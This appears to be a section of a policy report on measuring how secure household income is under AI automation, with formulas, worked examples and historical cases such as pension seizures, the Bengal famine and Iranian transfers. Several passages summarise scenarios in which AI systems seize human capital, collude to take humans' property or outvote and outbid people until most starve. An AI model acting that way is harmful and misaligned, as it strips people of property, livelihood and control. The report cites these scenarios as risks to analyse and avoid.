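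The best reason to think owned assets are hard to seize is probably that owners have an interest in defending one another. The rules that stop a government from seizing a cleaner's ten shares also protect a billionaire's ten million, and the billionaire can afford to fight a seizure. This only helps the cleaner if both own the same kind of asset. Argentina could take compulsory pension accounts without threatening anyone's house or private shareholdings, and Poland took pension funds' bonds but left their shares. On this view, a universal basic capital scheme would be safer if it gave people ordinary shares, with the same legal status as everyone else's, rather than units in a special account for the poor.

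### If AI systems disregard human property

These replies depend on the people who might defend property having some power. Growiec and colleagues describe two futures in which those people may have none. Both involve transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In one, autonomous AI systems own capital but respect human property rights. Their part of the economy grows so much faster that the human share of capital shrinks towards zero, though human owners keep their property and may still be comfortable.

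In the other future, the two economies compete for energy, land and minerals, and the AI systems seize all physical capital. They then set human incomes as they like, "potentially at zero". Growiec and colleagues assume in the rest of their analysis that this does not happen, because if it did, no policy for sharing capital among humans would matter.

In *Dos Capital*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economists often assume, without saying so, that private property will be respected. He is replying to Trammell and Patel, whose forecast of ever-growing inequality requires that it be respected indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. He finds this expectation odd in an essay that also calls for heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as the "nice" way of not respecting property. He also argues that AI systems will find it hard to do business if they aren't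 allowed to own things, but that if they are, they will invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital.

Some people hope that AI systems that own property would support the laws that protect it. Mowshowitz answers that AI systems could agree to take humans' property while respecting one another's, as has often happened to groups with wealth but little power. The pension takeovers lend this some support on a small scale, since governments took assets from only one class of owners and the other owners did not come to their aid.

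None of this makes transfers safer than assets. Mowshowitz points out that plans to redistribute wealth also rest on an unstated assumption that a working human government can collect its taxes. AI systems that ignored a share register would presumably ignore a tax demand too. In that future Murphy and Nagel's premise does lead to the sceptical conclusion, because assets and transfers would both depend on institutions that had lost their power. The secure-claim share cannot measure this risk, and a household scoring 100% would be no better placed than one scoring zero.

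### How the record compares with that of transfers

We can attempt a rough yearly rate for ordinary politics, as with the transfers. *Reversing pension privatization*, by Ortiz, Durán-Valverde and colleagues, counts thirty countries that fully or partly privatised their compulsory pensions between 1981 and 2014, and eighteen that had reversed this by 2018. Many of the reversals were much milder than Argentina's. For example, Slovakia, listed in Social Protection and Human Rights' *Reversing pension privatizations*, let workers choose in 2008 whether to return to the state system.

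If the private systems had been running for 15 years on average, the thirty countries would have 450 years of experience in total. The takeovers in Argentina, Hungary and Poland alone would then give a rate of 0.7% a year, or an 18% chance over 30 years. All eighteen reversals would give 4% a year, or about 71% over 30 years. The rate for federal food benefits, 1.6%, is between these two, and the rate for Alaska's dividend since 2016, 36%, is far above both. American Social Security has had no large cut in 86 years, so its record may well be better than that of compulsory private accounts.

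The comparison therefore supports a high rank for shares, homes and fund units that people hold in the ordinary way under working courts, but not a simple rule that assets are safer than transfers. The governments described here mostly left those ordinary holdings alone. However, the revolutionary governments of Russia after 1917 and Cuba after 1959 took businesses and land on a vast scale, and property rights enforced by the old courts were worth little afterwards. Compulsory accounts deserve a lower rank than their legal form suggests, especially if they hold mostly the government's own debt.

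Alaskans got nothing in place of the money they lost when the state cut its dividend, whereas Argentine savers got a state pension in place of their accounts. A takeover like Argentina's therefore lowers the strict secure-claim share, which excludes statutory entitlements, but may leave the broad share unchanged. Calculating the strict share with and without compulsory accounts can show this risk in advance. A retired couple with $10,000 a year from such an account, $5,000 from ordinary shares and $15,000 from a statutory pension would have a strict share of 50% if the account's income counts as secure and 17% if it doesn't.

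A government short of money may also take from both kinds of income at once. Argentina cut many state pensions by 13% in July 2001 and rescheduled the bonds held by private pension funds later that year.

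## Calculating the share and the coverage of basic needs

Once we know the legal class of each source of a household's income, two divisions are enough to describe how secure that income is. Let yᵢ be the yearly income from source i after tax. Let sᵢ be 1 if the source is a secure claim and 0 if it is not, and let B be the yearly cost of the essential basket for a household of that size. With n sources,

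secure-claim share: S = (s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ) / (y₁ + … + yₙ)

secure coverage: C = (s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ) / B

We constructed both formulas for this report. The share (S) is secure income divided by total income (Y), and the coverage (C) is secure income divided by the cost of essentials (B), so C = S × Y/B. A household with a share of 50% therefore has coverage of 5% if its total income is a tenth of the cost of essentials, and 500% if its total income is ten times that cost.

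The international standard for measuring the amounts is the handbook of the Canberra Group, a body of experts on household income statistics. Its definition of income includes receipts that arrive at least once a year and excludes windfalls, changes in the value of assets, and money from loans or from selling things. Its categories are less useful because "current transfers" includes state pensions, employer pensions, welfare payments, gifts from charities and money from relatives, which span much of the legal ranking from constitutional entitlements down to charity. Anyone calculating the share therefore has to classify each payment in that category by the law behind it.

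### A cut that raises the share

Suppose a household receives $6,000 a year from shares and $24,000 in grants that the legislature approves each year, and its essential basket costs $20,000. Its secure-claim share is 20% and its secure coverage is 30%. The legislature then cuts the grants to $4,000. The last column shows what would happen if it abolished the grants.

| | Before | After the cut | After abolition |
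|---|---|---|---|
| Income from shares | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Grants | $24,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Secure-claim share | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Secure coverage | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Total income / basket | 150% | 50% | 30% |

After the cut, the household can buy only half of its basket, yet its share has tripled. Conversely, an extra $10,000 in grants would have made the household better off but lowered its share from 20% to 15%. The share should therefore always be reported together with the coverage of basic needs.

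Secure coverage does not change, because it never included the grants. This is right for a measure of what the household would have left if it lost all its revocable income, but it means secure coverage can't show present hardship either. Total coverage, in the last row of the table, does show it. The difference between total and secure coverage is the income that somebody could still take away, measured in baskets, and it fell from 1.2 baskets before the cut to 0.2 after it.

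The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has the same problem with its welfare dependence indicator, which is also based on a share of income, so it publishes poverty rates as well. *Indicators of Welfare Dependence* (HHS, 2002) says these help show whether families' circumstances improve or worsen as dependence falls. Between 1996 and 1999, dependence fell from 5.2% to 3.3%, and families' circumstances improved, at least by the official measure, with poverty falling from 13.7% to 11.8%.

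More recently, dependence fell from 3.9% in 2022 to 3.7% in 2023, after a temporary expansion of food benefits ended, according to HHS's *Welfare Indicators and Risk Factors* (2026). But the percentage of households that had trouble affording enough food rose from 12.8% in 2022 (Crouse, 2024, *Welfare Indicators and Risk Factors*) to 13.7% in 2024, with nearly all of the rise in 2023. These figures do not prove that smaller benefits caused the hardship, because the fall in dependence was small and food prices were also rising. They do show that a share can improve in a year when more people struggle to afford food.

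### Weighting each source by its chance of lasting

The yes-or-no version gives the same zero to a pension that parliament has paid for eighty years and to a gift from a neighbour. A graded version replaces sᵢ in both formulas with a survival weight pᵢ, the chance that source i will still pay after T years. If the risk of losing the source is hᵢ in every year, then

pᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)ᵀ

After ten years, the weight is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the yearly risk is 5%, and about 90% if the risk is 1%. After thirty years the weights are 21% and 74%, so a graded figure means little unless its author states the number of years. Someone aged 80 might reasonably choose ten years, and the parents of a small child might choose a much longer period.

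Suppose the household's shares carry a 1% annual risk and its original $24,000 of grants a 5% annual risk. After ten years, the weighted income is about $5,430 from the shares and $14,370 from the grants, or $19,800 in total. Graded coverage is therefore 99%, but the household has only a 60% chance of being able to afford the basket, because it will have at least $24,000 if the grants survive and at most $6,000 if they end. Graded coverage averages good and bad outcomes, so it can be high even when one of the outcomes is destitution. Reports that publish it should also give the probability that the surviving income will cover the basket.

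The historical rates of loss for Alaska's dividend and for food benefits also need some care, because they count cuts of a quarter or more, or a missed month, and not the end of the payment. If a payment has a 5% chance each year of losing a quarter of its value, the expected remainder after ten years is (1 − 0.05 × 0.25)¹⁰, or 88%, rather than the 60% expected if each loss ended the payment. The yearly risk is also seldom constant. For US Social Security, a weight of 1 until late 2032 and 0.78 afterwards would be closer to the Trustees' projection than any smooth curve.

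The simple version makes the better headline figure, although it is crude, because two analysts who agree about the law will get the same number from it. The graded version depends on probabilities that nobody knows well, so it is probably best used to test whether a conclusion still holds when the assumed risks change.

### Wages and the zero-wage test

A wage counts towards total income but not secure income. Suppose an electrician earns $50,000 after tax, has the same $6,000 from shares and needs the same $20,000 basket. Her share is 11%, her secure coverage 30% and her total coverage 280%. If she loses her job, her share rises to 100% although her secure income has not changed, which is the same flaw as in the transfer cut example.

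The graded version could give her wage a survival weight based on layoff statistics. But those statistics come from an economy where most people who lose a job find another, and the question is what happens if they don't. A stress test answers it more directly. It sets wages to zero and recalculates everything that depends on them:

total coverage without wages = (Y − W + N) / B

W is the household's after-tax wages, and N is any new benefit it would qualify for. Wolff and Haveman, in *The Concept and Measurement of Asset Poverty*, also assume that earnings stop, but their asset-poverty test allows a household to use up its assets. A test with no end date should count only the income from those assets.

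Without new benefits, the electrician's result is 30%. This assumes that her wages fall to zero, which is extreme, and Growiec and colleagues also consider a stage in which AI can perform only some essential tasks by itself. It therefore helps to calculate how much of her wage she needs to keep, which doesn't require a wage forecast. Without her wage, she is $14,000 short of the cost of the basket. That is 28% of her $50,000 wage, so she could lose up to 72% of her pay and still afford essentials.

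The new benefits are harder to estimate. Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026), in *How resilient are EU welfare systems to unemployment shocks?*, simulated rises in unemployment in all 27 EU countries. On average, taxes and benefits absorbed about 44% of the market income that households lost, ranging from 17% in Bulgaria to 61% in Belgium. Benefits provided only 30% of this cushioning, and the other 70% came from taxes and social contributions, which fall when income falls.

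So if households lose €10,000 of market income, they have about €5,600 less to spend, because they save roughly €3,080 in taxes and contributions and receive €1,320 in benefits. Only the €1,320 belongs in the stress test, because W is already net of tax and owing less tax doesn't give a household money for food. These amounts are averages, and households differ. Bornukova and Riera Mallol find that lower income tax accounts for most of the cushioning for the richest fifth, while unemployment benefits and social assistance account for most of it for the poorest.

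Benefits tend to rise when wages fall. HHS notes that applications for food benefits and Supplemental Security Income increase in downturns, which is partly why welfare dependence rose from 3.3% in 2019 to 3.9% in 2022. But most people kept their jobs in that downturn and went on paying tax. If everyone's wages disappeared, the government would also lose the tax revenue from those wages.

The test therefore needs two versions. In the household version, only the electrician loses her wage. If she qualifies for $9,000 in benefits, her total coverage is 75%. In the economy-wide version, everyone loses their wages. If taxes on wages had funded 60% of the programme and nothing replaced them, her benefit would shrink to $3,600 and her coverage to 48%, even before counting the millions of new applicants. The government might well tax capital to fill the gap, as Growiec and colleagues propose, but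 her benefit would then depend on a law that has not yet been passed.

### Debt, owner-occupied housing and savings

Borrowing can make a household's claims look larger than they are. The Canberra Group's handbook records dividends and rents net of the cost of earning them, including interest, so a landlord who collects $12,000 in rent and pays $7,000 in interest on the flat has $5,000 of property income. The handbook also deducts items such as taxes, fines and support for relatives from income, but not credit card interest. This omission matters because an unpaid lender can go to court and may take the assets that made the income secure.

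Secure coverage should therefore subtract the yearly payments on all other debts, D, before dividing by the basket:

C = (secure income − D) / B

If the household with $6,000 from shares must pay $2,000 a year on a loan, subtracting the payment from its secure income lowers its coverage from 30% to 20%. Adding the payment to the basket instead gives 27%. The percentages differ, but both methods give the same result on whether a household reaches 100%, since secure income minus D is at least B exactly when secure income is at least B plus D.

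The saving from owning a home can also be either added to income or subtracted from the basket. Suppose the $20,000 basket includes $8,000 for rent, and a household that owns its home outright pays only $3,000 a year in property tax, insurance and repairs. Owning saves it $5,000. The Canberra Group treats such a saving as income, which statisticians call imputed rent. Adding it to the $6,000 from shares gives coverage of $11,000 / $20,000, or 55%. Subtracting it from the basket instead gives $6,000 / $15,000, or 40%.

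The lower figure is better because nobody can buy food with imputed rent. If the same household lived in a house that would rent for $28,000 and cost no more to run, its imputed rent would be $25,000. The first method would then put its coverage at 155%, although it would have only $6,000 in cash to meet $15,000 of bills. The second method would still put its coverage at 40%. The household could move somewhere cheaper and invest the difference, and its coverage would rise once it had. If it has a mortgage, the payments belong in the housing part of its basket, and deducting them again as debt would count them twice.

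The household whose grants fell to $4,000 is $10,000 short of its basket and could make up the difference by selling shares. If the shares yield 4%, it owns $150,000 of them, and selling the first $10,000 worth permanently reduces its income by $400 a year, which lowers its secure coverage from 30% to 28%. It then has to sell a little more each year, and the shares run out after about twelve years. The indicator does not treat those twelve years as secure because, under the Canberra Group's rule, sales of assets are not income.

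The handbook makes an exception for funded pensions. It counts them as income even when they use up the underlying capital, because retired people regard them as income and many have little else. It also discusses converting all of a household's wealth into a notional annuity, a level yearly payment that would exhaust it over a chosen period. For wealth K, a yearly return r and n years,

yearly payment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

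At a return of 3%, $100,000 would provide $6,722 a year for 20 years or $3,000 a year indefinitely. These amounts would cover 34% and 15% of the $20,000 basket, respectively. The Canberra Group warns that this method requires assumptions about the period and the return. For measuring security, the period is the main difficulty, because someone who draws $6,722 a year and lives for 21 years has nothing left for the last year. A life annuity bought from an insurance company avoids this problem, because the insurer must pay for as long as the customer lives. The whole annuity payment should therefore count as secure income, but only the $3,000 return should count for savings that the household manages itself.

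### Sources that fail together

Having two sources of income protects a household only if they don't fail for the same reason. If each has a 10% risk of failing in a given year and the risks are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of years. If they are perfectly linked, so that one never fails without the other, both fail in 10% of years. Between these extremes,

chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

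where p is the risk of each source and ρ is the correlation between the failures. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the chance is 5.5%.

A link between the risks to the two sources can hurt or help the household, depending on whether it needs both to pay for the basket. If either source alone would be enough, the household goes short only when both fail, which happens ten times as often if the risks are linked. If it needs both, it goes short whenever at least one fails, which happens in 19% of years if the risks are independent but only 10% if they are linked. The graded formulas don't account for either effect, because they add up weighted incomes one by one and so give the same coverage whatever the correlation.

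Analysts rarely have enough history to estimate ρ for a real pair of claims, but they can group a household's sources by who pays them and recalculate coverage without the largest group. Take a retired couple who need $20,000 and receive $12,000 in interest on their government's bonds, $6,000 from a constitutionally protected state pension and $6,000 in dividends from foreign companies. All three are secure claims, and coverage is 120%. Without the largest source, coverage is 60%. But the government pays both the interest and the pension, and Argentina in 2001 shows that a government short of money may cut both. Without either of them, coverage is 30%.

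Grouping by payer misses some links between incomes. A worker whose savings are in her employer's shares is counted as having two payers, her employer and the stock market, but the employer's bankruptcy could end both incomes. Transfers funded by taxes on wages also depend on wages, so a household with one earner and one pensioner is less diversified than it looks.

### From one household to a population

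To describe a country, it is much better to count the households with coverage below one, meaning that their secure income would not pay for the basket, than to average coverage across all households. An average can hide these households when ownership is concentrated, as it is for shares in the United States. The middle group by wealth, from the 50th to the 90th percentile, held 11.6% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The poorer half held 1.1%, according to a companion series, which leaves 87.3% for the richest tenth.

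Suppose ten households own shares in these proportions, with equal holdings within each group. The shares pay $200,000 a year in total, no household has any other secure income, and each household's basket costs $20,000 a year.

| Households | Secure income each | Secure coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Richest one | $174,600 | 873% |
| Next four | $5,800 | 29% |
| Poorest five | $440 | 2% |
| Average of all ten | $20,000 | 100% |

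Average secure income equals the cost of the basket, but nine of the ten households fall short, most of them by nearly the full cost. Real holdings are more unequal than this because they also vary widely within the richest tenth. Bayraktar cites figures from late 2025 in which the top 1% alone held 50.2%.

The secure-claim share is just as easy to distort. If each of the ten households also received a $20,000 grant, everyone could buy the basket, and half of all income would be secure. The average of the ten households' shares would be only 19%, because the richest household holds most of the secure dollars but counts for only a tenth of the average. The count of households with secure coverage below one would still be nine, which is the number that could not buy the basket if the grants ended.

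Averages are more misleading for secure income than for income in general. Growiec and colleagues quote Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. They also expect people with a lot of physical capital to have more skills and to own more of the AI. If that is right, secure income will tend to go to the households that are already best protected.

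Average consumption can rise while some households consume less. In the optimistic scenario of Bayraktar's model, automation raises total consumption by 18%, but unskilled households with little wealth consume 17% less than the same kind of household would without automation. They depend on wages, which automation has reduced, and own too few assets to benefit from the returns.

Counting households with coverage below one also has a weakness, since it ignores how far below one they are. The American middle group held 21.2% of equities in mid-2002, nearly twice its present share. Had it kept that share at the expense of the richest tenth, the four middle households in the example would have coverage of 53% instead of 29%, but the count would still be nine out of ten. The average shortfall would change, from 77% to 68%. It is the fraction of the basket that a household's coverage leaves out,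 averaged over the population, with zero for households above one. Poverty researchers pair a headcount with a poverty gap for the same reason.

The shortfall will be especially useful at first. Few people of working age could live on their dividends today, so nearly all of them would have coverage below one if statutory entitlements were excluded. This would remain true for years even if ownership spread quickly. Pensioners would need separate counts with and without statutory entitlements, because for many the result depends on whether Social Security counts as secure.

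## Correcting for the price of food, housing and energy

A household can keep every asset it owns and still become unable to afford essentials if their prices rise faster than its income. Suppose its fund pays $30,000 a year and its essential basket costs $20,000. Its secure coverage, meaning secure income divided by the cost of the basket, is 150%. Twenty years later the fund pays $45,000 but the basket costs $60,000, so coverage has fallen to 75%. The household's secure-claim share is 100% throughout, as no one has seized its assets or voted to cut its payments.

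If secure income grows by g and the cost of the basket by b over the same period,

new coverage = old coverage × (1 + g) / (1 + b)

which here is 1.5 × 1.5 / 3 = 0.75. The household would need $60,000 a year to pay for the basket, and $90,000 to be as safe as it was at the start.

Official statistics might show no loss, because a consumer price index averages price changes, weighting each good by how much people spend on it. Suppose essentials have a weight of 40% and triple in price over the twenty years, while the price of everything else halves. The index then rises to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 times its old level. That is inflation of 2.0% a year, the rate that the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank aim for, and it matches the growth of the household's income. Measured this way, the household's real income is unchanged, but it would buy three times as much software or clothing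 as before and only half as much food.

This example illustrates relative price risk, the risk that what a household must buy becomes more expensive relative to what it earns or owns. A real price index would probably reflect more of this risk than the example suggests. Food, housing and energy make up more than half of the American consumer price index, so if their prices tripled, the index would rise by at least half even if everything else became free. But the index gives more weight to households that spend more, so people who spend most of their money on rent and groceries would still face much higher inflation than the index showed.

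### How essentials could become scarce in a growing economy

The argument that AI could cause such a change runs roughly as follows.

1. AI and robots do most of the work, so businesses want more of whatever these machines need, mainly electricity, metals, water and sites to build on.
2. A business that can earn more from a hectare or a megawatt-hour than people can pay for food or heating outbids them.
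3. Higher prices for land and energy feed into rents, food prices and fuel bills.
4. Goods that need a lot of work but few raw materials become cheap, because machines do the work.
5. The average price may therefore hardly move while essentials become unaffordable.

The first four steps resemble an argument about the loss of human influence over the economy in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). They expect that people might struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy, even while entertainment in virtual worlds remained plentiful. They treat this price squeeze as the more extreme case. In the milder outcome they describe, people keep a good living standard and lose only their relative influence. The fifth step is an inference from their argument, since a general price index stays stable only if the rises and falls roughly cancel out.

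Kulveit and colleagues describe a second danger. If people account for a shrinking share of all spending, producers may stop making some things for them and let the supply chains decay. Coverage cannot measure this, because a basket has no meaningful cost if part of it is no longer for sale.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a story based on a similar idea. Robots gain legal rights and become the main producers and consumers around 2030. Trade between robots drives up stock market indexes, which stop reflecting human prosperity. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but robots outnumber them as both voters and consumers, and most of humanity starves, though nobody intended it. The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

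The bidding in this story already happens on a small scale. American farmers paid about $160 an acre to rent cropland in 2025, and solar developers often offer several times as much. But solar farms occupy far less than 1% of American farmland, and a government could forbid converting more if food were running short. The story therefore holds only if people lose their political power as well as being outbid for land.

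It also matters who receives the higher price. When a data-centre company outbids a farmer for a field, the money goes to the field's owner, who can then afford more expensive bread. People whose income doesn't come from land are the ones at risk of being unable to afford it.

### Labourers with work and herders with animals

Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) contains the best-known analysis of how people lose access to food that exists. A person's exchange entitlement is the set of all bundles of goods they can obtain for what they own, including their labour, through trade, production or social security. They face starvation if no bundle in the set contains enough food. This can happen because they lose what they own or because what they own buys less. Sen points out that food can become less affordable even when its supply is unchanged, if other groups become richer and bid up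 the price.

His main example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. By his figures, the supply of rice that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But Britain was fighting Japan from Bengal and financed much of its military construction by printing money. Demand drove up the price of rice in 1942, and in 1943 farmers and traders held back their stocks because they expected prices to rise further.

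Farm labourers received little of the new money. Across the province their wages rose by about a quarter from their level at the start of the war, while the price of food grains nearly quadrupled, so a wage bought 32% as much grain. Sen also found wage and price records for one district, Birbhum. Between December 1941 and May 1943, an unskilled man's daily wage there rose by 35% and the price of rice by 457%, so a day's work bought 24% as much rice. Barbers did even worse, since by that summer a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as before.

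People whose income came as rice were safer. A survey of villages found that 1.3% of peasants and share-croppers became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6% of farm labourers and 9.6% of fishermen. In normal times a share-cropper might live no better than a labourer, and he bore the risk of a bad harvest. But he was paid a share of the crop, which he could eat whatever its market price.

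The critique *Professor Sen's version* argues that the production figures are unreliable because they came from forecasts made while the rice was growing. These forecasts used subjective estimates of the planted area and likely yield, and so would not have fully accounted for damage from a cyclone. The critique also argues that a second set of estimates does not confirm the figures, because both sets rest on the same data. If the harvest was much smaller than Sen believed, Bengal is weaker evidence that richer buyers alone can cause a famine. It would still show that a man with a full-time job and a rising wage can lose three quarters of his access to food.

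The herders of Harerghe, in Ethiopia, owned their animals. At normal prices, a calorie of meat or milk cost about twice as much as a calorie of grain, so they sold animals to buy grain and got around half of their calories from crops. A drought in the early 1970s killed many of the animals and left others emaciated. The herds were also their savings, so many families had to sell animals at the same time, when the harvest had failed too and grain was scarce. The price of animals collapsed relative to that of grain.

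The amount of grain a herder could obtain depended on both losses:

grain = number of animals × price of an animal / price of grain

If a herd shrank by 40%, for example, and each remaining animal sold for enough to buy only 30% as much grain as before, the family could buy 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the original amount. Sen calculates that real losses, measured this way, were 84% in southern Ogaden, 86% in northern Ogaden and 92% in the Issa desert. In both parts of Ogaden, where most of these herders lived, the fall in the amount of grain each animal could buy contributed more to the loss than animal deaths did.

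No official had confiscated the animals, so the herders' secure-claim share would have looked high even during a famine. Their case also suggests a risk for a population that lives on shares in AI companies. If food became expensive and everyone sold shares to buy it, share prices would fall just when people needed the money.

Further north, herders in the Awash Valley had already lost much of their dry-season grazing to commercial farms before the drought began. Their case is closer to the solar-panel story than Bengal is, because a more profitable use of the land had pushed out the people who lived off it. *Ethiopian Famines 1973-1985* accepts that this way of thinking explains which groups became destitute, but attributes the famines mainly to a fall in the food supply. The cause doesn't affect the coverage calculation, since a basket costs the same whether a drought or a rival buyer has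 raised its price, but it matters a great deal for forecasting, because AI would act as the rival buyer.

### Payments that stay the same while prices rise

During the First World War, Germans lent their government nearly 100 billion marks by buying war bonds, most of which paid 5% a year. A retired couple with 100,000 marks in bonds received 5,000 marks a year, which would have been a comfortable income in 1914. In November 1923 a loaf of bread in Berlin cost around 200 billion marks, so the couple's interest bought almost nothing, even though the government had not confiscated the bonds and could pay the interest in full. A law of 1925 restored some of the loss, but it gave most holders of public bonds only 2.5% of the original value, compared with 25% for mortgage lenders.

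Owners of physical assets fared better, though not equally. Farmers had food and could repay their mortgages with nearly worthless marks. Homeowners still had somewhere to live, but landlords' rental income lost nearly all its value because the government held rents down while other prices soared.

Iran's cash transfer lost value in the same way, but more slowly. In December 2010 the government raised energy prices steeply and in return began paying every Iranian about $40 a month. The Economic Research Forum calculates that the payment cut the poverty rate from 22.5% to 10.6%. Over the next five years prices more than doubled while the payment hardly changed, so it lost more than half its value. Iranians had in effect exchanged a subsidy on fuel and bread, which would have been worth more as market prices rose, for a fixed number of rials.

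Sanctions caused part of the inflation, but the programme also cost more than the higher energy prices brought in, and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover the difference. In *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment*, Salehi-Isfahani concludes that cash transfers should finance themselves rather than draw on the general budget. He also notes that the economic crisis eroded public support for the programme. Inflation therefore reduced what the payment could buy and made it politically harder to fix.

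In Germany nearly all prices rose together, so an income linked to the general price level would have kept most of its value. In Iran's current inflation, the prices of essentials are rising faster than other prices. In July 2026 consumer prices were 87.9% higher than a year earlier, but food prices were 128% higher, according to Alsumaria's *العقوبات تضيّق الخناق.. كيف تواجه طهران أزمة المعيشة؟*. Imported rice had risen by 211% and solid cooking oil by about 400%. An income that kept pace with the general index would have bought only 82% as much food as the year before (1.879 / 2.28). The minimum wage rose by about 60%, so it would have bought about 70% as much food.

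The Iranian government had tried to protect people from rising food prices. After protests that began in December 2025, it introduced a monthly credit of 10 million rials a person, then about $7, which can be spent only on food. It promised to raise the credit whenever staple foods became more expensive, according to Akbaba and Amoyeva's *Власти Ирана рассматривают вопрос об увеличении продовольственной помощи населению* (2026). In the summer the credit was still 10 million rials. A member of parliament complained in Radio Farda's *غلبه گرانی بر ارزش کالابرگ* that the government had lengthened the list of eligible goods from 11 to dozens instead of raising the credit. By October the government was again promising larger credits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran counters US sanctions with inflation controls, food vouchers*. A food voucher whose value is set in money protects people from rising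 food prices no better than cash does.

### Which claims keep up with the basket

To compare claims, suppose the $20,000 basket consists of $8,000 for rent, $6,000 for food, $3,000 for energy and water, and $3,000 for medical care. Twenty years later, rent costs $28,000, food $18,000, and energy and water $12,000, while AI has reduced the cost of medical care to $2,000. The basket now costs $60,000. Each household in the table starts with $30,000 a year, and general prices rise by 50%, as in the first example.

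| Claim | Income afterwards | Basket left to pay for | Coverage before | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonds | $30,000 | $60,000 | 150% | 50% |
| Bonds or benefits linked to general prices | $45,000 | $60,000 | 150% | 75% |
| AI shares, if dividends double | $60,000 | $60,000 | 150% | 100% |
| Farmland, if its rent follows food prices | $90,000 | $60,000 | 150% | 150% |
| Benefits linked to the basket | $90,000 | $60,000 | 150% | 150% |
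| Ordinary bonds and a home owned outright | $30,000 | $35,000 | 200% | 86% |
| Ordinary bonds, with food, energy and water provided free | $30,000 | $30,000 | 273% | 100% |

Ordinary bonds do worst because their payments never change. Governments also sell bonds that follow the general price index, and US Social Security payments rise with a similar index. Payments linked to prices in this way would have protected Germans from the inflation of 1923, but they give only partial protection when the prices of essentials rise faster than the average.

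The result for AI shares is little more than a guess. Their dividends might grow tenfold, and the household could then easily pay for the basket. But if AI companies compete hard and all need the same power and sites, much of the profit could go to the owners of the power and sites. Fortune's *AI doesn’t end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) argues that this has already happened in many cases. And most people own too few shares for even rapid growth to help much. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that the lower-earning 40% of Americans own shares worth $1.7 trillion, slightly less than one year of their wages. If those shares paid out 4% a year, they would replace about 4% of the wages.

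Farmland is the closest modern equivalent of the share-cropper's rice. Its rent should rise if food becomes expensive because land is scarce, and the owner can lease to a solar company instead if it offers more than a farmer can. Farmland protects its owner less if food becomes expensive because of energy, since the farmer would then spend much of his earnings on fertiliser and diesel and have less left for rent. A government facing hunger might also cap food prices or farm rents, as Germany did with housing.

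The homeowner in the table pays no rent, only the same $3,000 a year in running costs as in the earlier example, so he needs $35,000 rather than $60,000. If he had the fund from the first example, which pays $45,000, his coverage would be 129% instead of 75%. Property tax could reduce this advantage if the value of his land rose. Owning the home also wouldn't protect him from higher food prices, and he couldn't easily use part of its value to buy groceries without moving or borrowing.

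A benefit linked to the basket gives full protection only while the law keeps the link. A legislature can quietly replace one link with another, as Britain's did for the state pension in 1980. Germany's guaranteed minimum is somewhat stronger, because the Constitutional Court said in 2014 that the legislature must respond to a jump in the price of something essential, such as household electricity, without waiting for the regular adjustment.

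Direct provision also takes items out of the basket of goods a household has to buy, and wartime Bengal shows that it can work even in a famine. Employers and the government guaranteed food supplies to more than a million workers in Calcutta and their dependants, and the city experienced the famine mainly as an influx of starving people from the countryside. But guaranteeing food to some people without increasing the supply makes it more expensive for everyone else. From March 1943 the government bought rice for Calcutta in the rural districts at whatever the market price was, and the price there rose very sharply.

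### The case that essentials will become cheaper

Many economists would expect the basket to become cheaper. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas compares AI with the mechanization of farming. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and less than 2% are today. Machines greatly increased production, food prices fell and people ate more, while spending moved to manufactured goods and then to services. Imas expects AI to have the same effect on everything that machines can make. Work that people value because a person does it, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, would remain scarce. He calls this the relational sector. Very little of an essential basket belongs to it, apart from some medical care.

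*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Patel's interview with Imas and Trammell, includes an argument about people with small savings. If capital becomes productive enough to replace most workers, either interest rates will be high or the prices of machine-made goods will fall fast, which is nearly the same thing. In both cases, a small amount of savings soon buys a great deal. If the price of the basket fell from $20,000 to $8,000, for example, coverage would rise from 150% to 375% even for the holder of ordinary bonds.

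This argument depends on people having savings, and about a quarter of Americans have no net savings. Imas also says that his account works best for rich countries, because poorer ones have built their economies on making the commodities that machines would make cheap. But neither point is evidence that essentials would become more expensive.

The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues comes down to what essentials are made of. Let θ be the part of a product's cost that pays for inputs machines cannot easily multiply, such as land. Let a be the factor by which the price of those inputs changes, and m the factor for all other costs. If producers keep using the same mix of inputs,

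new price / old price = θ × a + (1 − θ) × m

Suppose AI reduces all other costs by 80%, so m is 0.2. If scarce inputs account for 20% of the cost of bread, its price rises only if those inputs become more than 4.2 times as expensive, and triples only if they become 14.2 times as expensive. If land accounts for half the cost of a flat, the rent rises once land becomes more than 1.8 times as expensive, and triples when it becomes 5.8 times as expensive. Producers can use less land by building higher or growing more on each hectare, so the thresholds are probably higher than these. A threefold rise in the price of the whole basket would therefore require land and energy to become far more expensive, and housing would become unaffordable long before bread did.

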